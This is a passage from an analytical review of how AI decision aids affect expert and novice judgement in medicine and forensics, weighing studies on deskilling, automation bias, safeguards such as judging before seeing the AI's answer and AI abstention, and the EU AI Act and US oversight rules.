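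All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 28 years of experience. In the three months before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Over about the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

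The study did not randomise doctors to AI exposure, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without it. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The doctors may also have spent less time looking, but the study had no data on this.

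The results with AI add to the doubt. Once the doctors had AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with it, down from 28.4% before it was introduced. If they had lost only the ability to work without help, they should have done at least as well with AI as they had before. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become less attentive even when AI was helping them.

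The decline was also uneven. It was largest at the two clinics that had started with the highest detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Detection fell by 15.1 points among the five female doctors and by 2.9 among the 14 male doctors, so a few individuals may account for much of the change. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before.

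If AI did cause the decline, three months seems a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, and cite an experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI. A drop in motivation and focus might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that tested what happens after doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Doctors who had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies counted as experienced. The table shows how often each group found a polyp they judged to be at least 5 mm across.

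| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did reliably worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two, so the trial could have missed a modest decline. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm in Poland may have been temporary, because researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while the doctors were still using AI on other days. It is also possible that AI did not cause the Polish decline.

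Early exposure to AI may even help trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

The Norwegian trial is also one of the few to compare how AI affects experienced and inexperienced doctors in real work. Only the inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI (unadjusted odds ratio 1.37, compared with 0.92 for experienced doctors). Comparing these published ratios gives a p-value of about .01 for the difference, which probably overstates the certainty because there were only 13 doctors and each may respond to AI differently. But a retrospective single-centre study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy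 practice* (2025), found a similar pattern. Trainees found adenomas in 51.5% of colonoscopies with AI and 27.2% without, while experienced doctors did not improve significantly.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may have had less to gain from AI, or they may have disliked it and mostly ignored it. Greater skill is a doubtful explanation, since the inexperienced doctors found more polyps even before they used AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced doctors may have searched more carefully or overestimated the size of polyps.

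Doctors judged polyp size by eye, so the inexperienced ones could have raised their detection rate by becoming readier to call a small polyp 5 mm, without seeing any more polyps. The Polish measure required a laboratory to confirm each adenoma, but it too counted only successful detections. Doctors who became less willing to remove doubtful tissue would find fewer adenomas even if they could recognise them as well as ever. If clinics also recorded how much harmless tissue each doctor removed, researchers could tell whether AI had changed doctors' skill or how much evidence they required before removing tissue.

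## What the reviews find when they count the studies

Several research groups have counted how many published studies found a difference between experts and novices. Their results conflict, and most of the counts cover accuracy or agreement with the AI, not the evidence threshold.

### A count of 45 medical studies

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed count. They searched for studies published between June 2013 and May 2025 in which at least 30 healthcare professionals used AI to make decisions. Of 5,850 articles, 45 qualified, and 34 of those examined expertise. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied without combining the results into one estimate.

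| What the studies compared | Result | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in performance with AI | Similar for experts and non-experts | 9 |
| | Larger for experts | 2 |
| | Larger for non-experts | 6 |
| Agreeing with the AI, or switching to its answer | Less common among experts | 4 |
| | No clear relation to expertise | 7 |
| Following wrong advice | Less common among experts | 2 |
| Trust in the AI, or belief that it helps | Lower among experts | 4 |
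| | No relation to expertise | 1 |

Jackson and colleagues conclude that experts may benefit less from AI, though the results are mixed. The performance counts support this only weakly. Eight studies found a difference, split six to two, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time if both directions were equally likely.

The nine "similar" results include a trial of a chatbot for diagnosis and a study of chest X-rays, both of which Jackson and colleagues cite in their introduction as examples of AI that did not improve performance. "Similar" gains can therefore mean that neither group gained anything, which is not what most readers would assume. According to the review's list, another nine of the 45 studies examined expertise and measured performance, but they are missing from this count.

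The behaviour counts are harder to check. Jackson and colleagues report that seven studies found no clear relation, but they cite only three of them. They also count four studies in which experts agreed less often, but one of these is listed as measuring attitudes, not actions. These may be small slips, but with so few studies, moving one or two can change the overall impression.

The two studies on wrong advice come closest to testing whether expertise protects against bias, and both favour experts. However, ten of the listed studies examined both expertise and whether the AI was correct, and the review reports how experts and non-experts differed on wrong advice for only one of them. The second favourable study is not among the ten. The other nine may not have made the comparison, or may have found nothing worth mentioning.

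This reveals little about the evidence threshold. Of the 33 studies that measured performance, 26 relied mainly on accuracy, four relied mainly on a measure of discrimination designed to be independent of the threshold, and one used only the hit rate.

Jackson and colleagues suggest that experts' lower trust may be appropriate because experts have less to gain from AI. This is plausible for experts as a group, and it fits the theory that more skilled people should change their judgments less in response to advice. But they also found that individual clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. An expert who accepts less advice overall will follow less wrong advice, even if they are no better at recognising it.

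### Online workers and people doing their own jobs

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and attributes the disagreement to the choice of participants and tasks. The list of nine repeats one paper and omits two that appear in the breakdown that follows, so the corrected count is ten to four.

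| Participants and task | Found automation bias | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers with no stake in the task | 5 | 0 |
| People with relevant knowledge, unfamiliar task | 2 | 0 |
| Domain experts, task from their own work | 3, with much weaker evidence | 4 |

The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from only 14 studies. If the type of participant and task made no difference, a gap this large between the last row and the other two would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

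The table also has no row for novices with a strong reason to get the answer right, so readers can't use it to separate the effect of expertise from the effects of motivation or familiarity with the task. The difficulty of the task may matter too, because most of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict something uncertain, such as whether an offender would commit another crime.

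Nor does the last row mean that experts are safe at work, as Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment showed.

### The older view that novices are more susceptible

Before these reviews, the usual reference was *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011). According to *Can Less Be More?* (de Vries, Franke and Schrills), it found that experts and novices are both susceptible, novices more so. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) also cites it for the view that experience may reduce over-reliance without eliminating it. Romeo and Conti's own review of 35 newer studies lists professional expertise as one of several interacting factors.

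There is fairly little evidence for the older view. Goddard's doctoral thesis, which gives the full systematic review, includes 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields, but only eight of them are about experience. In one study it describes, physicians changed their diagnosis 24% of the time when a computer disagreed with them. More experienced physicians were less likely to change, but the correlation was slight.

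The eight studies also mix two kinds of experience. Experience with a task may help people recognise bad advice, while experience with a system may make them stop checking it. In one of the eight, people monitored a system less well as they became familiar with it. A radiologist who has read scans for 20 years and used the same software for five has both kinds of experience, which may have opposite effects.

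### How a count can hide a real effect

Goddard also pooled four medical studies that compared people who saw wrong computer output with people who did not. The risk ratio in the table is the error rate with the wrong output divided by the error rate without it, so a value above 1 means that the wrong output increased errors.

| Task and year of study | Errors with wrong output | Errors without it | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
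|---|---|---|---|
| Heart traces, 1995 | 87% | 70% | 1.24 (1.02 to 1.51) |
| Heart traces, 2003 | 52% | 43% | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) |
| Drug orders, 2006 | 53% | 40% | 1.31 (0.92 to 1.87) |
| Heart traces, 2009 | 40% | 26% | 1.57 (1.05 to 2.37) |
| All four | 54% | 42% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

All four studies found effects in the direction of harm, and together they give fairly clear evidence of it. Counting significant results would instead suggest an even split, since two of the intervals include 1 and two do not. The pooled interval is probably too narrow because the analysis treats every decision as independent, even though the 360 decisions in the 2003 study, for example, came from only 30 physicians. The analysis also does not separate experienced from inexperienced users.

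Differences between experts and novices are even easier to miss, because they are differences between two changes. Suppose that AI really does lower novices' thresholds by 0.30 and experts' by 0.15. Eleven research teams each test 40 experts and 40 novices with and without AI, and individual shifts have a standard deviation of 0.4:

standard error of the difference = 0.4 × √(1/40 + 1/40) = 0.09

chance of a significant result in one study = about 39%

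expected number of significant results = 11 × 0.39 = about 4

So about four teams would report that experts shifted less and seven would report no clear difference, even though experts were better protected in every study. This split matches Jackson and colleagues' count of behaviour. The match may be a coincidence, since their studies measured different things, but it shows that "four against seven" is weak evidence against a real difference. Counting more studies of this size would not help, because about six in ten would still find no clear difference. Pooling the 11 studies would give an estimated difference of about 0.15, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.10 to 0.20.

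A small study can even be counted on either side. de Vries and colleagues compared 11 physicians with 10 medical students on children's forearm fractures, using one system that recommended an answer and another that let users test their own hypotheses. The effect of changing the system did not differ significantly between the two groups. In their abstract, however, they suggest that only novices over-relied on the second system, based on a medium-sized difference (0.57 standard deviations) on cases with wrong output. The 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 1.4, so the true difference could be very large or slightly in the other direction. A reviewer could record this study as "no difference" or as "novices more susceptible", depending on whether they used the statistical test or the abstract.

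### Different experts and different measures

Larger samples would not remove every disagreement, because studies define "expert" differently. In Jackson and colleagues' review, experts usually had more years of experience or a higher level of training than non-experts, but some studies compared sub-specialists with specialists, while others compared residents with medical students. A resident could therefore be a novice in one study and an expert in another. All of the participants were healthcare professionals, so even the "non-experts" knew far more than the online workers in the explainable-AI survey.

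Experts are also more accurate before they see the advice, which leaves them less room to improve. Even if an expert and a novice both weigh the advice perfectly, a reviewer may record a larger gain for the novice and conclude that the expert resisted the advice.

Rates of agreement have a similar problem. Eight of the 18 studies of behaviour in Jackson and colleagues' review measured how often clinicians agreed with the AI. Experts will often agree with an accurate system because they have reached the same answer themselves, as the airport screeners seem to have done. The same skill makes them agree less with an inaccurate system. Two studies could therefore find opposite effects of expertise just because one used a more accurate AI.

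Reviewers in neighbouring fields have had the same problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, reviewed 140 studies and found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently across tasks.

### What a pooled analysis would need

A pooled analysis would start with how far AI moved the experts' threshold in each study, how far it moved the novices', and the uncertainty in the difference, which is the interaction between AI and expertise. Both groups should come from the same study and judge the same cases. Comparing radiologists in one study with online workers in another would confuse the effect of expertise with that of motivation.

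Researchers would therefore have to publish hits and false alarms for each group, with and without AI, and separate the cases by what the AI recommended and whether it was right.

Years of practice are easy to report, but studies would be easier to compare if they measured participants' skill without AI. Researchers should measure this skill on separate cases, so that they don't classify someone as an expert because of a lucky score on the test cases.

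If researchers shared their data on individual decisions, an analyst could apply one definition of expertise to all the studies and account for one person's decisions resembling each other. Campagner and colleagues have shown that such data can be pooled. They applied the same measures of influence to about 15,000 decisions from four medical studies.

The analyst could then test whether the difference between experts and novices depends on the system's accuracy or on when people see its advice. Research on human–AI teams already provides an example to follow. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) is a meta-analysis of how well people and AI perform together, and *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed its studies to examine the role of learning and feedback.

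A pooled analysis could also keep small studies, because it gives imprecise results little weight. Jackson and colleagues excluded 222 articles at the final stage of selection because they had fewer than 30 participants, and the mammogram experiment, with 27 radiologists, would also have been too small. But pooling cannot recover unpublished results. If researchers report an interaction only when it is significant, the average will exaggerate the difference between experts and novices. Preregistering the comparison would reduce that risk. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, recommend preregistered trials at several centres, with shared outcomes that prioritise safety and errors.

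Just eight experiments as precise as the airport one, analysed together, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.15 between experts' and novices' shifts, if the difference were the same in all of them. If it varied between professions or systems, the analysis would need more studies, and the average could be a poor guide to any one profession.

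## Safeguards for expert users, and what the rules assume

Designers and employers can control whether and when people see an AI's output, and how much of it they see. Researchers have tested most of these safeguards on lay people or small groups of clinicians, and have usually measured accuracy rather than thresholds.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who record their own judgement before seeing an AI's have to examine the evidence without a suggestion in mind. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 150 lay people in Spain. Participants read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. They also had to confirm or change an assessment from a fictitious AI, which was wrong about the third defendant. Half gave their own rating before seeing the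 AI's assessment, and the other half saw the assessment first.

On the third defendant, 66% of those who judged first were right before they saw the AI's assessment, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong assessment, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not reliably better than the other group's 34% at the same step. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine clearer cases, had the same result. Judging first improved people's unaided judgement but not the decision they made when they could see the AI's answer.

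Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong assessment, 32 gave the right answer and the other 32 must have chosen "medium". A forensic examiner who reacted this way might change a correct "match" to "inconclusive". The first judgement therefore protects a case only if it still counts after the AI has answered. Agudo and colleagues suggest that a third party should settle disagreements between the person and the system, which would take more staff time.

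A medical study found that seeing the AI's advice first was better. In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (2023), Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues randomly divided 44 cardiology residents and specialists into two groups, who read 20 heart traces with a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The table shows their accuracy without explanations from the AI.

| | Working alone | Own judgement first, then AI | AI first |
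|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 45% | 63% | 83% |
| Experts | 66% | 68% | 82% |

The first two columns come from the same 21 readers, who appear to be the ones whose data Campagner and colleagues later reanalysed. The experts in that analysis may have rejected so much correct advice partly because they had just committed themselves to an answer. If the two groups were equally skilled, judging first removed nearly all the benefit of the AI for experts (they gained 2 points instead of 16) and about half of it for novices.

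However, the AI-first novices' overall accuracy of 83% seems surprisingly high. Even if they accepted every correct suggestion, they would have needed to get 43% of the traces with wrong advice right to reach it. Novices working alone got 45% of all traces right, so wrong advice would have done the AI-first group almost no harm. That group may have been more skilled to begin with, but this can't be checked because they never worked alone.

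The same paper's second experiment gives weaker support for showing advice first. Twelve radiologists read knee scans with an AI that was right 80% of the time, sometimes seeing its advice first and sometimes making their own judgment first. When the AI gave only an answer, the more expert radiologists were 85% accurate in either order, and the less expert ones were slightly more accurate when they judged first (84% against 81%). When the AI also highlighted the regions behind its answer, both groups did better if they saw the advice first.

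### Hiding scores and shuffling lists

Hiding the similarity scores and shuffling the candidate list would leave fingerprint and face examiners with only the images to judge. Stewart and Kukucka propose this for face recognition but did not test it. Some fingerprint specialists had already proposed it for their field.

If the list were shuffled, the closest lookalike, which is the most dangerous candidate to favour, would no longer usually come first. Examiners would still favour the top of the list, though. In Dror and Wertheim's follow-up experiment, false identifications clustered near the top even when the order was random.

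Shuffling the candidate list slows examiners down. If the true match is usually first on a ranked list of 20, an examiner who works down the list usually finds it at once. On a shuffled list, the examiner has to look at 10 or 11 candidates on average. Hiding the scores removes evidence that can be useful, because the examiner then sees strong and borderline results presented the same way.

A compromise is to reveal the scores after the examiner has recorded a decision, and to document any change. Stewart and Kukucka note that this would not necessarily prevent bias but would make it visible. Experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that this caution is warranted, since people who had judged first still deferred to wrong advice.

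Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent, such as someone who had died before the crime. At present, an examiner who picks the wrong person from a list may never find out. Picking a known innocent would reveal the error immediately, and a laboratory could count such errors to estimate its false-alarm rate.

### Slower designs and visible uncertainty

Judging cases takes longer with a hypothesis-driven design. At the speeds of Benk and Miller's lay participants, someone could judge about 74 cases an hour with this design, compared with 125 with a plain recommendation. That delay might be unacceptable in a busy screening clinic but would hardly matter in a laboratory that spends hours on one comparison. It is unknown whether this design keeps experts' thresholds steady, because the one small comparison of physicians and students, by de Vries and colleagues,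 did not measure them.

Showing the AI's uncertainty takes less time, but Jackson and colleagues found only two medical studies of it that met their criteria. In one, showing the AI's level of certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI expressed high certainty. In the other, explanations of low-certainty advice helped experts but not non-experts. Clinicians may need to know the field well to use low-certainty advice.

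Another approach is to show advice only when the clinician is unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School proposed this in a talk summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. His team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI outperformed most of them, but giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. Uncertain advice from the AI made their performance worse. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases it was confident about and clinicians read the rest, with its help available when they were unsure.

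The weakness of this plan is that people can be confident and wrong. An expert who rarely feels unsure would rarely see the AI's advice, including when it could correct a mistake.

### Letting the AI abstain

An AI can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared several ways of dividing chest X-rays between an AI and physicians. Accuracy was highest, at 87%, when the AI read each X-ray first and passed the uncertain ones to a physician. It was 82% when the physician read first and passed uncertain ones to the AI, and 81% when physicians worked alone. These results come from a simulation that assumed physicians would judge the uncertain cases just as they would have without an AI.

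In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients who were struggling to breathe, and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For others, a message that the AI deferred to them replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones.

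The table covers only decisions where the AI was wrong or would have abstained. The last two rows are calculated from the published error rates.

| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated when treatment was needed | 69% | 59% | 58% |
| Treated when it was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.12 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

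Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments, but clinicians still missed more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, although they had to tick a box confirming that it was not one. Their threshold for treating seems to have risen slightly, and they also became worse at telling who needed treatment. Both estimates are rough because they are calculated from published rates with wide margins of error.

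Longer training did not clearly help. Showing the wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 10 points among physicians and by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time. Withholding the predictions restored 2 of the physicians' 10 points and 13 of the other group's 18. Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups (11 and 10 points), but by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such tools before, compared with 13 among the rest. Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences, and the clinicians with AI experience were more likely to be physicians.

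Abstention also affects how people respond when the AI does give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, by Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, analysed data from 455 people recruited through Prolific, who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as how to invest or which credit card to choose. Each question had two good answers and several poor ones. Participants answered, saw the AI's response and could then change their answer.

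The AI always advised one group, but declined to advise the other on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two questions, both groups received a recommendation that differed from their own answer, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Highest self-rated expertise (115 people) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
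| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = .016), although the small fall among everyone else was not significant on its own. The self-rated experts also found the task less mentally demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. The researchers argue that constant advice tires confident people, so they stop considering it. This is plausible, but in their analysis the lower mental demand accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points.

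These "experts" were people who rated their own financial skill highly. Measured accuracy did not predict how people responded to abstention, so confidence seems to have mattered more than skill. The AI also never gave wrong advice, so the experiment shows that abstention can make confident people more open to advice, but not that it helps them reject bad advice.

### Why one safeguard may not suit everyone

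In the finance experiment, the average effect was close to zero because the self-rated experts and the other participants moved in opposite directions. A company that tested the same feature on all its staff together might conclude that it had no effect.

A safeguard that makes people less willing to change their minds has a similar problem, because it reduces the benefit of correct advice along with the harm from wrong advice. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and its errors are independent of the user's. Suppose also that when users disagree with the AI, they switch to its answer 60% of the time, and a safeguard cuts this to 30%.

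| | User right on 50 cases alone | User right on 90 cases alone |
|---|---|---|
| Misled by wrong advice, before and after | 6, then 3 | about 11, then 5 |
| Corrected by right advice, before and after | 24, then 12 | about 5, then 2 |
| Total right, before and after | 68, then 59 | 84, then 87 |

The safeguard halves the amount of wrong advice each user follows, so it would look successful in a study that measured only wrong advice. But the weaker user ends up with nine fewer correct answers, and the stronger user with three more. Whether the safeguard helps depends on whether the user is better than the AI, which a senior title doesn't guarantee. The experts in the heart-trace study were right 66% of the time alone, slightly less often than the AI, and already rejected most of its useful corrections, so a safeguard that encouraged them to resist more would have been a mistake.

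Novices who follow wrong advice may benefit from making their own judgment before seeing it, while experts who ignore good advice may need to see it earlier or less often. Employers could choose each person's interface based on measured skill. Using self-rated expertise, which is easier to collect, would give the most confident staff the expert version whether or not they were good at the task.

### What European law expects of the overseer

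The EU's AI Act sets the most explicit rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

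These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law covers.

The two articles assume that a competent person who knows about automation bias can correct for it. The evidence supports part of this. More skilled people usually make fewer mistakes when the advice is wrong, mainly because they have better evidence of their own. There is much less evidence that awareness protects them. The physicians in Pakistan had taken an AI course that covered how to evaluate answers critically, but flawed advice still lowered their scores. The evidence is stronger for the law's provision on support, if that includes enough time. A ten-second countdown made experienced pathologists rely more on the AI.

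For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum work. The Act does not require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion. The Mayfield case shows why this matters, since the examiner who verified the fingerprint knew that a colleague had already declared a match. Two people looking at the same close lookalike may also make the same mistake even if they work independently.

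Neither article requires an organisation to test whether its overseers catch the system's errors. Agudo and colleagues warn that human oversight can give a false sense of security, and cite RisCanvi, a tool that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials there reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. Measuring how much of that agreement is deference would require recording the officials' judgements before they saw the tool's estimate.

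### American rules on clinical software

In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exemption in guidance it revised in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images or signals does not qualify, so tools that read mammograms or heart traces remain medical devices.

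The exemption assumes that professionals who can see the reasons for a recommendation will judge it on its merits, but explanations do not reliably have that effect. Of the 13 medical studies Jackson and colleagues found on how explanations affected performance, five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. For example, when the less expert radiologists in the knee-scan experiment judged first and then saw the AI's answer with a highlighted map, they were 73% accurate, compared with 84% when they saw the answer alone.

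The FDA's guidance excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for a recommendation. The 2026 revision is more permissive about software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. This recommendation-driven design shifted lay people's thresholds in Benk and Miller's experiment. It is unknown whether it shifts physicians' thresholds as much, and the exemption applies equally to first-year residents and specialists.

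### Forensic guidance and the trained examiner

American guidance on face searches also relies on the person who checks the result. A 2017 policy template for police agencies from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance treats a search result as an investigative lead, not an identification. Under the template, a trained examiner compares the images, and other trained examiners then review the conclusion.

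This assumes, first, that the users are trained, but the US Government Accountability Office found that many at the FBI and other federal agencies were not. Stewart and Kukucka add that many agencies do not require training in face recognition, and that research has found the benefits of such training to be small and inconsistent. A job title is no substitute for training, since the Australian passport officers matched faces no better than untrained people.

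The guidance also assumes that trained examiners can set aside whatever the search suggested. Facial examiners are good at comparing faces, but this does not show that their decision thresholds stay the same after they see a search result. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment by van den Eeden and colleagues (2019) in which biasing information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it influenced students. That information concerned the case and did not come from an algorithm, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about search software.

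A US advisory body, the National Commission on Forensic Science, went further in 2015 and urged examiners to base their conclusions only on the physical evidence. Hiding scores and using blind verification would put that advice into practice. Without these safeguards, examiners have to ignore information already in front of them, which people find hard to do.

### What an organisation can measure for itself

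A hospital or police laboratory can test its own staff without waiting for better studies. It can give them cases with known answers, some with the aid and some without, and count hits and false alarms. Half the staff should see one set of cases with the aid and the other set without it, and the other half should do the reverse, so that differences between the sets cancel out. Jackson and colleagues recommend measuring the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, because how much a person should rely on a system depends on which of them is more accurate.

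The cases should resemble the hard ones in real work. A face search test, for example, should use lookalikes the software has picked out rather than random strangers. The cases should also include wrong output from the system. The laboratory should calculate thresholds separately for each kind of output. It should also count "inconclusive" answers separately, because a shift may appear in those answers first. Mixing the test cases into routine work, as Dror and Wertheim did, keeps people from being unusually careful.

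The results will be more precise for groups than for individuals. If an examiner accepts 80% of true matches and 10% of false ones, and judges 50 of each with the aid and 50 of each without it, the margin of error on that examiner's shift in threshold would be about ±0.44, which is larger than the shift of 0.26 among the airport screeners. If individual examiners' true shifts vary moderately (a standard deviation of 0.2), the average shift for 20 examiners would have a margin of about ±0.13, and the difference in average shift between 20 experienced and 20 newer examiners would have a margin of about ±0.19. Small laboratories would need to pool their results.

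Managers should group staff by years of service and also by skill, measured on separate cases without the aid. They can then compare each group's shift with the shift the system's accuracy would justify, and decide whether the extra hits are worth the extra false alarms. Repeating the test every year and after each major software update would show whether staff had come to rely more on the system or lost some of their unaided skill.
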